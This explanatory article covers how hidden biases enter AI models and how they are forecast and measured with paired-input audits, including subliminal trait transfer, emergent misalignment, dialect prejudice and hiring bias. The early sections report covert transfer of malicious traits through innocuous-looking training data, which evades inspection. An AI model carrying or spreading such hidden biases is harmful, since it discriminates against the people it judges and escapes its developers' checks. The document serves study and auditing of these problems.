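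Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They discarded every list that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 lists for training. After training, they asked the student each of 50 questions 100 times. In one version with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

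The effect depended on the training method, the system prompt and the animal. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. A medium-sized correction passed on the preference best, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. The figure of 50.4% comes from tests with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) as in training. Without a system prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9%. None of their tests passed on a preference for dolphins.

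Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. That may be right for the open models they tested, but it isn't very reassuring, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Cloud and colleagues' main condition for transfer was that teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one, though it mentions other work in which a trait did pass between model families. A likely explanation is that an instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write. A student with the same weights can imitate those changes by shifting in the same direction, which also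 gives it a liking for owls. The same numbers have different associations in another model.

So a developer can't always foresee a bias by reading the training data. The lists produce a preference for owls only in combination with a particular set of starting weights, so an inspector trying to keep biases out would approve every list. A bias can also be more harmful than a preference for owls. When Liu and colleagues used a teacher with malicious instructions, 29.55% of the student's answers were malicious.

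### Forecasts from the data and the starting model

Developers usually have the starting weights, so they can use the starting model to score the training data. Liu and colleagues give each example a score they call the preference gap, which is the logarithm of the example's probability when the model has been told to love owls, minus the average logarithm of its probability under neutral instructions. If the owl instruction makes a list 20% more likely, the gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Lists written by an owl-loving teacher have a positive gap on average, because a model tends to write what its instructions make more likely.

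The researchers sorted examples into ten groups by this score and trained a separate student on each group. They then measured how far each student had moved in the direction of the trait after 200 training steps. The correlation between score and movement was between 0.77 and 0.85 in four settings. For single examples and single steps it was only 0.05 to 0.27, so the score can rank batches of data but predicts little about the effect of any one example. Movement also didn't always show up in what the students wrote. In further runs, students based on Qwen behaved worse when their malicious training data had higher scores, while students based on Llama, Meta's open model, showed little difference.

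Other forecasts use the model's activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. They proposed using these vectors to flag training data that would change a model's character. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a simpler method. They ran the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations at the end of each example. Then they added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. If the examples carry a hidden bias towards pandas, the model should mention pandas more often. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

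| Hidden preference in the data | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are impressive, given that keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found nothing in any of the four datasets. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but is far too low, at 22% compared with an actual 98.4%. The forecast for New York is wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so something about the fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the hidden preference, and the method missed it.

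Even the good forecasts probably make the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried different multiples of the average and reported the best result for each case, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which multiple will work best. They also used datasets made up entirely of biased examples, and they expect forecasting to be harder when such examples are mixed with normal data. Still, the forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of computing time on one chip, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning, so the method could serve as an early warning.

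They made similar forecasts for safety. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of hostile prompts. The method forecast that fine-tuning on a harmless-looking set of instructions with no safety topics would raise this to 52.1%, and the actual figure was 44.85%. The method again predicted the right direction, but this time it overestimated the size of the change.

A forecast can also correlate highly with the outcome while giving little information about the data. Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on insecure computer code can lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first training step on such code would shift a model's preference between a good and a bad answer to questions unrelated to code. The calculated shifts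 predicted how the preferences moved over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80.

This method gives a developer choosing between two datasets only a faint signal about which one will do damage. The first training step on the insecure code gave almost the same pattern across questions when the code was labelled as teaching material, and a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards the bad answers slightly more than the insecure code did. Nadaf acknowledges that the calculation mostly forecasts which questions are easy to shift. The experiment also covers only one model, which has 14 billion weights.

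All these forecasts require somebody to name the trait first. Wang and colleagues asked about pandas because they had put the pandas there.

### Stereotypes that form on the job

Some biases don't come directly from the training data. Résumé experiments usually look for stereotypes that a model already has when it starts work. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Princeton and the University of Chicago looked for stereotypes that a model develops about made-up groups while it is working.

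The model plays a hiring consultant in the invented town of Toma City, whose residents come from the villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village applies for a single job, such as doctor, banker, receptionist or janitor. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. In the standard version, every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit for any job, regardless of village.

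The researchers used an index to measure how strongly hiring sorted each village into particular kinds of job. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires are never perfectly even. Human players scored 0.84, and leading language models averaged 1.39. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the study covered 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 separated the villages most. Newer and larger models generally separated them more than their predecessors did, even though they do better on standard tests of bias.

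The models had little to gain from doing anything else. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, as happens nine times out of ten, hiring another is a good choice. Always hiring from the same village for the same kind of job earns 36 points on average, and so does hiring at random. The score doesn't favour either policy, much as the standard test didn't favour any of D'Amour and colleagues' 100 networks. But a player who always hires from the same village generalises from one lucky hire to the whole village, and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

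Experiments that changed the odds support this explanation. When every applicant had only a 10% chance of success, GPT-4o had to keep trying other villages, and its hiring came close to random. With success rates that it rated as realistic for each job, the separation returned, though less strongly. Telling models to be fair helped only somewhat. A bonus for variety worked for nearly all of them. It gave a full point for the first hire from a village in a given kind of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Most models then spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would. However, Wu and colleagues point out that such a bonus can lower overall success if the groups really differ, for example in education.

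The model's stereotype of the Weki builds up in its input, which contains the record of earlier hires. The weights don't change during the game, and searching the training data for prejudice against the Weki wouldn't reveal the cause. Someone who knew how people play the game could have foreseen that models would form stereotypes, but nobody can foresee before the game starts which village will get the janitors' jobs, because that depends largely on early luck. An employer who plans to let a model learn from its own hires could first run the game with invented groups to see how quickly the model settles into a hiring pattern.

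### What is foreseeable so far

Developers have the best chance of foreseeing a bias if it earns reward or lowers the error in training. They can do this with simple counts, as long as somebody thinks of the feature to count. For fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, they can often forecast whether the model will shift towards a trait they have named, but they can't reliably forecast how large the shift will be. If the strength of a bias depends on the random seed, they can forecast only a range.

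None of these studies predicts biases from the enormous text collections that language models are first trained on, and none of the methods produces a list of biases that nobody has thought of. Both gaps are large, and I expect the second to last longer because closing it takes imagination as well as computing power.

Even the forecasting methods that work require the training data, the weights or the activations, which the makers of closed models generally don't share. A bank that wants to use Claude Sonnet 4 for loans therefore has to test the finished model.

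## How does comparing two inputs reveal a bias?

To test a finished model, the bank changes one thing in an application and checks whether the decision changes too. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this logic the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause or a necessary part of the cause. In one of his examples, a magnetic needle swinging on a silk thread comes to rest much sooner with a copper plate beneath it than without one, so the copper must be slowing it down.

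A bank that reads its rejected applications and notices that many mention a temple is using a weaker method, which Mill called the method of agreement. This method can suggest a cause but can't establish one, because the rejected applicants may have something else in common, such as low incomes.

Mill saw two difficulties with the method of difference that matter for neural networks. The first is that the two cases may happen to differ in some other way. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard compared an animal's paralysed leg with its healthy one, and often found that the paralysed muscles responded to stimulation for two to four times as long. Mill pointed out that the two legs of any one animal might also differ in some other respect, so the experiment needed many animals. The second difficulty is that one change can introduce several differences at once. An antidote has many properties,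 and any of them might be the one that stops the poison. But if many antidotes work and have only one known property in common, that property is probably responsible. For the same reason, Arcuschin and colleagues tested for gender in several ways, changing the first name in some experiments and only the pronouns in others. If both changes shift decisions in the same direction, the oddities of a particular name are unlikely to explain the shift.

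### Résumés in Boston and Chicago

Social scientists have long used the method of difference to test employers for bias. In some studies, two actors of different races apply for the same job in person. The researchers match the actors for height, dress and manner and train them for days, but the two still differ in many ways and know what the study is about. Written applications avoid both problems, and British researchers were using them by 1970.

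For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé of each strength had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the names from birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago didn't readily associate with the expected race.

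Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At these rates, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 points, so a white name raised it by as much as about eight extra years of experience.

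The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences between the résumés can't explain the gap. Whether employers reacted to race or to something else the names suggested, such as social class, is a separate question. But the résumés were not strict contrastive pairs. The four sent to each employer differed in other ways too, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would have become suspicious. Of the employers, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 the African-American ones, while the other 1,166 treated them equally, mostly by calling nobody. Some of the 111 may have preferred a white applicant's résumé for reasons unrelated to the name. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, acknowledges that the average didn't show that any particular firm was at fault.

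### Why a network is an easier subject

The bank can send the same model the same application twice, changing only the name. A language model keeps nothing between conversations unless someone puts it into the input, so it processes the second version with no memory of the first.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, base a legal argument on this advantage. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator with access to an algorithm can find out how its decision about any candidate would have changed if something about the candidate had been different. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this depends on regulation that requires companies to store the algorithm and its training data and let others experiment with them.

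Testing an algorithm is also much faster than testing people. Mullainathan recalls that the résumé study took months of faxing and setting up voicemail before it produced any data. When he and other colleagues later examined an algorithm that allocates health care, the work was like running it hundreds of thousands of times to see what it would do with a given patient.

The bank has to make sure the model starts fresh with each version. Some chat products store notes about earlier conversations, and a model that sees both versions in one conversation can compare them. A model that works with a record of its own past decisions, like the hiring consultant in Toma City, also gets a different input each time. So the bank should send every version as a separate request, with no stored history, to the same release of the model.

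### From one sentence to a thousand pairs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its model reacts to religion. It writes two sentences to compare, "I volunteer at my temple on Sundays" and "I volunteer at my library on Sundays". If it instead compared the temple sentence with no sentence at all, a change in the decision might be due to the volunteering or the extra length rather than to religion.

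In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took similar care when they adapted résumé audits to language models, asking the models to answer yes or no to interviewing a candidate. In one experiment, they added membership of a college's alumni group to each résumé. They compared Howard University, a historically black institution, with Georgetown, both in Washington, and Morehouse College with Emory University, both in Atlanta. They matched each pair by city and, broadly, by standing, so that region and prestige would explain as little as possible of any difference in the models' answers.

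The bank then draws 1,000 past applications at random and makes two copies of each, one with the temple and one with the library. It keeps the instructions, the model and the settings the same, and sends the 2,000 letters in random order so that a temporary server fault is unlikely to affect one version more than the other. The table shows an invented result.

| | Library version approved | Library version rejected |
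|---|---|---|
| **Temple version approved** | 600 | 60 |
| **Temple version rejected** | 25 | 315 |

The model made different decisions in 85 pairs, which are the discordant pairs. Let b be the number approved only with the temple, c the number approved only with the library, and n the number of all pairs. Then

effect size = (b − c) / n = (60 − 25) / 1,000 = 3.5 percentage points.

This equals the difference between the two approval rates, 66.0% and 62.5%, because the 600 applicants whom the model approved twice count towards both rates and cancel out.

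### Is 60 to 25 more than luck?

Some pairs would be discordant even if the temple made no difference, because a language model's answers are partly random. But each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. In 85 tosses we expect 42.5 heads, with a standard deviation of √85 / 2, or about 4.6. The bank got 60, which is 17.5 more than expected, or 3.8 standard deviations. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses the square of this number:

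χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 35² / 85 = 14.4.

The p-value is about 0.00015. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the feature has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The formula leaves out the 915 pairs with matching decisions, since they don't show which version the model favors. The pairing is still essential. If the bank ignored which letters belonged together and compared 66.0% of one thousand letters with 62.5% of another thousand, the p-value would be about 0.10, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the variation in the decisions comes from differences between applicants, and pairing removes that variation.

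This explains why a third of the 52 biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found have a confidence interval (the range of effect sizes that fit the data) that includes zero, even though all 52 passed a strict version of McNemar's test. The researchers used McNemar's test to detect biases but calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate samples, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for loan applicants from ethnic minorities, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. An interval that accounts for the pairing, estimated from the published p-value, would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

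With only a few discordant pairs, the formula becomes unreliable. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had oversensitive airways only afterwards and one only before. The formula gives a p-value of 0.034. But eight coin tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to one in 18 of 256 possible results, which gives a p-value of 0.070 and isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

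Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of 10/256, or 0.039. In the 9,595 scenarios they checked with no real difference, its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. They advise against the exact count because it is so cautious that it misses too many real differences.

### Testing a hundred features

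With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty features that have no effect will still pass. Testing 100 such features produces about five false alarms on average and, if the tests are independent, a 99.4% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of features tested. The temple result, with a p-value of 0.00015, passes the corrected threshold for 100 features (0.0005) but not the one for 1,000 (0.00005).

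The same 85 pairs can count as proof in one search but not in another, because the chance of a false positive grows with the number of features tested. Among 1,000 features without any effect, there is a chance of about 14% that at least one will reach a p-value of 0.00015 by luck. The bank can still investigate the temple. It can pick the ten most suspicious features, draw new applications and test only those ten, with a threshold of 0.005.

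The correction has to cover all the features the bank tested, including the uninteresting ones it doesn't report. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested between 30 and 190 features per model, which put their significance thresholds between about 0.0003 and 0.0016. Comparisons between models need the same correction. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for such statistics, reanalyses a public ranking of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models aren't significant after correction.

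Checking the results too often also produces false alarms. If the bank checks after every hundred pairs and stops as soon as the p-value is low enough, each check is another chance to mistake a random difference for a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues also check their results in stages, usually four to six, but they set a much stricter threshold for early results. If the final threshold is a p-value of 0.0005, which corresponds to 3.48 standard deviations, a result based on a share t of the available pairs has to reach 3.48 / √t. After a quarter of the pairs that is 6.96 standard deviations, so only a very lopsided result ends the test early.

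### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs the bank needs depends on the smallest effect it wants to detect and on how sure it wants to be of detecting it. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would catch a real effect of that size four times out of five. The number is roughly

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × d / δ².

Here d is the share of pairs that are discordant and δ is the effect size. The p-value threshold determines z₁, which is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the bank wants to detect an effect of 3 percentage points, it needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 870 pairs. If it tests 100 features with the Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 3.48 and the bank needs about 2,070 pairs for each feature. The table gives the pairs needed per feature in other cases, again with 10% discordant.

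| Effect to detect | One feature tested | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 750 | 960 |
| 3 points | 870 | 2,070 | 2,660 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 18,660 | 23,970 |

Detecting an effect one third the size takes nine times as many pairs. Going from 100 features to 1,000 adds less than a third to the pairs needed for each feature, but the bank has to run those pairs for every feature. A search through 100 features for effects of 3 points takes 414,000 decisions if no test stops early.

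Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 4 to 5 points with their usual samples of 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, assuming the model's answer differs between the two inputs in 20% of pairs. The median effect they report is 3.1 points. They probably missed other biases of about that size, especially where the model's answers were noisy.

They also write that their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds, because their strict tests suppress borderline cases. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that the biases they found are larger than they measured. Suppose a bias is really 3 points and the bank tests it on 870 pairs with a significance threshold of 0.0005. The result passes only if the measured effect is at least about 3.7 points, so whenever the bank detects this bias, it overstates it. Measuring the bias again on new applications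 corrects the error.

### When the same letter gets different answers

Suppose a model approves an applicant with probability 0.70 if the letter mentions a temple and 0.55 if it mentions a library. If the bank samples one answer to each version, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, the model approves only the temple version in 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% of pairs and only the library version in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. The difference is 15 points, the same as the difference between the two approval probabilities. But 48% of the pairs are discordant, and the formula for n shows that more discordant pairs require a larger sample.

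The number of discordant pairs is therefore a poor estimate of how many applicants the temple affected. The bank can measure the noise by sending the library version twice and counting how often the two answers differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, called a null test, on two samples from the same model. If 70 pairs of identical letters are discordant, most of the 85 discordant pairs in the real experiment are probably noise too, but their 60-to-25 split is still evidence of a bias.

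A null test can also help reveal a bias that McNemar's test misses. In the made-up loan network with six weights, a landline helps applicants with high incomes and hurts those with low ones. If the two groups are equally large, as many decisions may flip one way as the other, which makes the effect size zero. But that network always gives the same output for the same input, so a null test would find no discordant pairs. Any discordant pairs that appear when only the landline changes, even if they split evenly, would therefore show that the landline matters. Testing high and low incomes separately would then show which applicants it helps and which it hurts.

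*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends several ways to reduce the noise. One is to average several answers to each version. Another is to skip sampling and read the probability that the model's next token is "approve", which gives the gap between 0.70 and 0.55 directly. The second method only works if the model answers without reasoning first, and some providers of closed models don't release these probabilities.

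Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. The temperature controls how randomly the program chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. A model that answers immediately would then approve the applicant in both versions, and the 15-point effect would disappear. Another applicant, whose approval probabilities were 0.51 in one version and 0.49 in the other, would get opposite decisions every time. The bank should run its test at the temperature it plans to use for real customers.

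Collecting more answers also doesn't replace testing more applicants. If the bank sends 100 pairs of letters ten times each, it doesn't have 1,000 independent pairs, because the ten answers about each applicant are correlated. The same is true of ten paraphrases of one letter. The bank can average the answers to each version, calculate one difference per applicant and base its statistics on those 100 differences. Mistakes like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

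### Kinds of contrast

A sentence about a temple is easy to swap for one about a library. Other features call for other kinds of edit.

| Kind of contrast | Example |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word | In a university application, "Christopher" and "he" become "Christina" and "she". |
| Deleting or masking a part | A résumé loses its mention of fluent Spanish, or a grey square covers the metal token on an X-ray. |
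| Setting two cues against each other | A star appears in a corner where the training pictures always had a moon. |
| Rewriting in another dialect | "I'm usually at work by seven" becomes "I be at work by seven", as in African American English. |
| Generating an altered image | An image model adds a chest drain to the X-ray of a patient who has none. |

Swapping a word is the least likely to change something else by accident, and a simple program can do it thousands of times. But it only works for features that a word or two can express. Deleting a part can show that the part matters, without anyone having to choose a replacement, but the result may look unusual. A résumé without its line about Spanish is only slightly shorter, but a network trained on X-rays may never have seen a grey square covering part of an image and could react to the square itself.

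Giving the network an input in which two features point to different answers shows which feature it follows. Geirhos and colleagues did this with shape and position by moving the stars and moons around.

Features such as dialect and tone are spread over the whole text, so changing them requires rewriting it. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications in casual and formal language. In one pair, the applicant has either "been pretty good about handling my money" or "been diligently managing my finances". The facts about the loan are the same, but "diligently" arguably describes a more careful person than "pretty good". Someone has to check that a rewritten application still makes the same claims, which is harder than checking a swapped name.

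Generated images have the same problem, but it is harder to see. While adding the drain, the image model may also sharpen the ribs or smooth out the grain, and the network might react to those changes. The tester can compare the two images pixel by pixel to see what else changed. The tester can also have the image model redraw the original X-ray without adding anything, then use that copy in place of the original so that both versions carry similar traces of the editing.

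## What hidden biases have such comparisons found?

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists know of no sign in a chest X-ray that shows the patient's race, but neural networks can recognise it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks designed in the 2010s on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

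The researchers first suspected that the networks were using ordinary proxies for race, such as body weight or diseases that are more common in one group. But body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing, and disease patterns and breast density each reached 0.61. Bone density also differs somewhat between populations, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, so the researchers capped pixel brightness. The AUC for recognising Black patients stayed around 0.95.

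Next they removed parts of the information in the images. One kind of filter blurs an X-ray until only broad patches of light and dark remain, and another keeps only edges and fine grain. The networks could recognise race from either. The review *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* points out that the networks could do so even when the images were so degraded that experts couldn't recognise them as medical images. Masking parts of the picture didn't locate the cue either, because every region seemed to contain some of it.

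Deleting one part of an input at a time is a poor way to find a cue that is spread across many parts. Suppose an X-ray contains 21 independent hints about which of two groups a patient belongs to, each pointing the right way 65% of the time. A network that goes with the majority will be right 92% of the time. If a researcher hides ten of the hints, the network will still be right 85% of the time. Hiding any single hint makes almost no difference, so the researcher could test all 21 in turn and conclude that none of them matters.

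Researchers can't make a strict contrastive pair for race in chest X-rays, because they can't change a patient's race. They can only vary things that might reveal it. William Lotter's 2024 paper, *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, examined how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter trained networks to predict race on two large public collections, then changed the contrast settings and the field of view of the test X-rays. The networks' race scores shifted, although the patients were the same. The scores also varied with the direction of the X-ray beam and with whether technicians had used a portable machine, which they often do for patients too ill to stand. These practices differed between racial groups in the collections, so the networks could use them as clues.

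Lotter's result partly explains how networks recognise race, but they might still do so if every hospital took its images in exactly the same way. Lotter writes that many factors probably contribute. Technical habits at one hospital can't easily explain why the networks of Gichoya and colleagues did so well at others. The rest of the cue could be something in the body that anatomists haven't described or a technical habit that many hospitals share, and nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

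Heart ultrasound gave a different result. The 2022 paper *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution, but their predictions of race were weaker and generalized poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks based their predictions of race on known confounds, such as conditions that are more common in one group. An unexplained cue in X-rays is therefore no reason to expect one in every kind of scan. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are much simpler data than images.

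These results don't yet show a bias in diagnosis, because Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, and a network trained to find pneumonia may not use the same information. Other studies give reason to worry that it does. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that networks wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they came from under-served groups, including Black patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that diagnosis networks use demographic shortcuts. The networks whose activations contained the least demographic information often treated groups most equally at new hospitals.

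Lotter also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses. A diagnosis network outputs a score, which counts as a finding if it is above a chosen cut-off. Lotter set a separate cut-off for each type of view, without using patients' race. A hospital can do the same without fully knowing what causes the gap.

### The same sentence in two dialects

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues played listeners in Montreal recordings of people who each read the same passage in French and in English. The listeners didn't know they were hearing each speaker twice, and they rated the same speaker differently in each language. Their ratings revealed attitudes to the languages that the listeners might not have admitted.

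Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this experiment to language models. They took about 2,000 tweets in African American English and paired them with versions in standard American English. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in one version and "feel too real" in the other. The prompt never mentioned race. It might say only that a person who says such a thing "is", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to adjectives as the next word:

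score of an adjective = average over all pairs of log [p(adjective after the African American version) / p(adjective after the standard version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version of a text and 0.001 after the other version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the adjective with African American English. This method can detect shifts in probability that are far too small to change the word the model writes.

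The team tested versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning at Princeton in 1933, in which students chose words to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models most strongly associated with the dialect included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and overall the models' associations were closest to those the students had reported before the civil rights movement. When the researchers asked about Black people by name, the newer models gave much more favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". An auditor who only used the word "Black" would have found a mildly positive attitude.

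The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary criminal trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

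Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were simply reacting to unusual spelling or grammar. Single features of the dialect were enough to bring out the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features brought them out more strongly. Appalachian and Indian English did not bring them out to the same degree. This makes a general bias against nonstandard writing an unlikely explanation, though a tweet and its translation may still differ slightly in tone.

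The trials are a less realistic test than they seem from the numbers. A court would not convict someone because of a tweet about bad dreams, and a model with no relevant evidence can only base its verdict on the wording. A loan application includes an income and a repayment history, so dialect could have much less influence there, or just as much for borderline applicants. The experiment shows which way these models were biased when they had no relevant facts.

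Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was no weaker. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, similarly taught models to speak well of Black people without removing the associations with the dialect. Those associations remain because a person rating answers can recognize an insult but can't tell that a job recommendation would have been better if the applicant had written "they feel".

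All of these models date from 2019 to 2023, so we can't draw definite conclusions about current ones from the conviction rates. Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). They paired sentences in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with standard German. All the models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. But calling someone a dialect speaker produced a larger bias than showing the model text written in dialect, the reverse of the American pattern. This is probably because developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but few have considered German dialects.

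### Hiring tests that became more realistic

Developers test for race and gender bias, and by 2025 leading models passed the usual résumé tests, at least when the prompt warned them against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks asked whether the models would still pass if the prompt looked more like one an employer would write.

The study used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement on fairness. Two of the warnings explicitly prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and four smaller open models, all now at least a year and a half old.

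When the prompt gave no details about the employer, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer immediately with yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

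The largest gap averaged 12 points across the four warnings and reached 15 with particular warnings. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gaps came from passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page. The gaps stayed about the same size when those passages were deleted, and also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and the defence contractor Palantir. The warnings are harder to rule out as a cause because every prompt contained one.

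Part of the jump may come from stricter selection, even if the bias itself stays the same. For example, a model might give each candidate a hidden score, with scores following a bell curve, and add a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations for Black candidates. If it interviews 95% of white candidates, it will interview 96.7% of Black candidates, a gap of 1.7 points. If it interviews only 50% of white candidates, the same bonus produces a gap of 7.9 points, because many more candidates are close to the cutoff.

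The open models did become stricter with company details, interviewing between 40% and 83% of candidates, down from between 86% and 95% in the simple test. Mistral Small went from 87% to 40%, which by this calculation would roughly double its gap. But the gap grew more than fivefold, so the details must have had some other effect too. Still, a test in which the model approves nearly everybody shouldn't reassure a bank, and one in which it rejects nearly everybody is just as uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost every candidate under the strictest instruction, so the researchers had to use an older version for that test.

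Removing the names didn't solve the problem. In the college test, where only an alumni group hinted at race, the open models favoured the historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over Georgetown and Emory. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a strict General Motors prompt. Even well-matched colleges differ in more than race, so the test alone can't prove that race was the reason. Changing the models' activations gave better evidence.

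### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks warned the models not to use race. They also tried to make information about race unavailable to the open models, whose activations they could access, by applying a method called affine concept editing at each layer.

1. Feed the model short invented scenarios, such as decisions about jobs and credit, that differ in the race of the person described. Average the activations for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
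2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies. Then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction u, along which the activations for the two groups differ.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u). The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.
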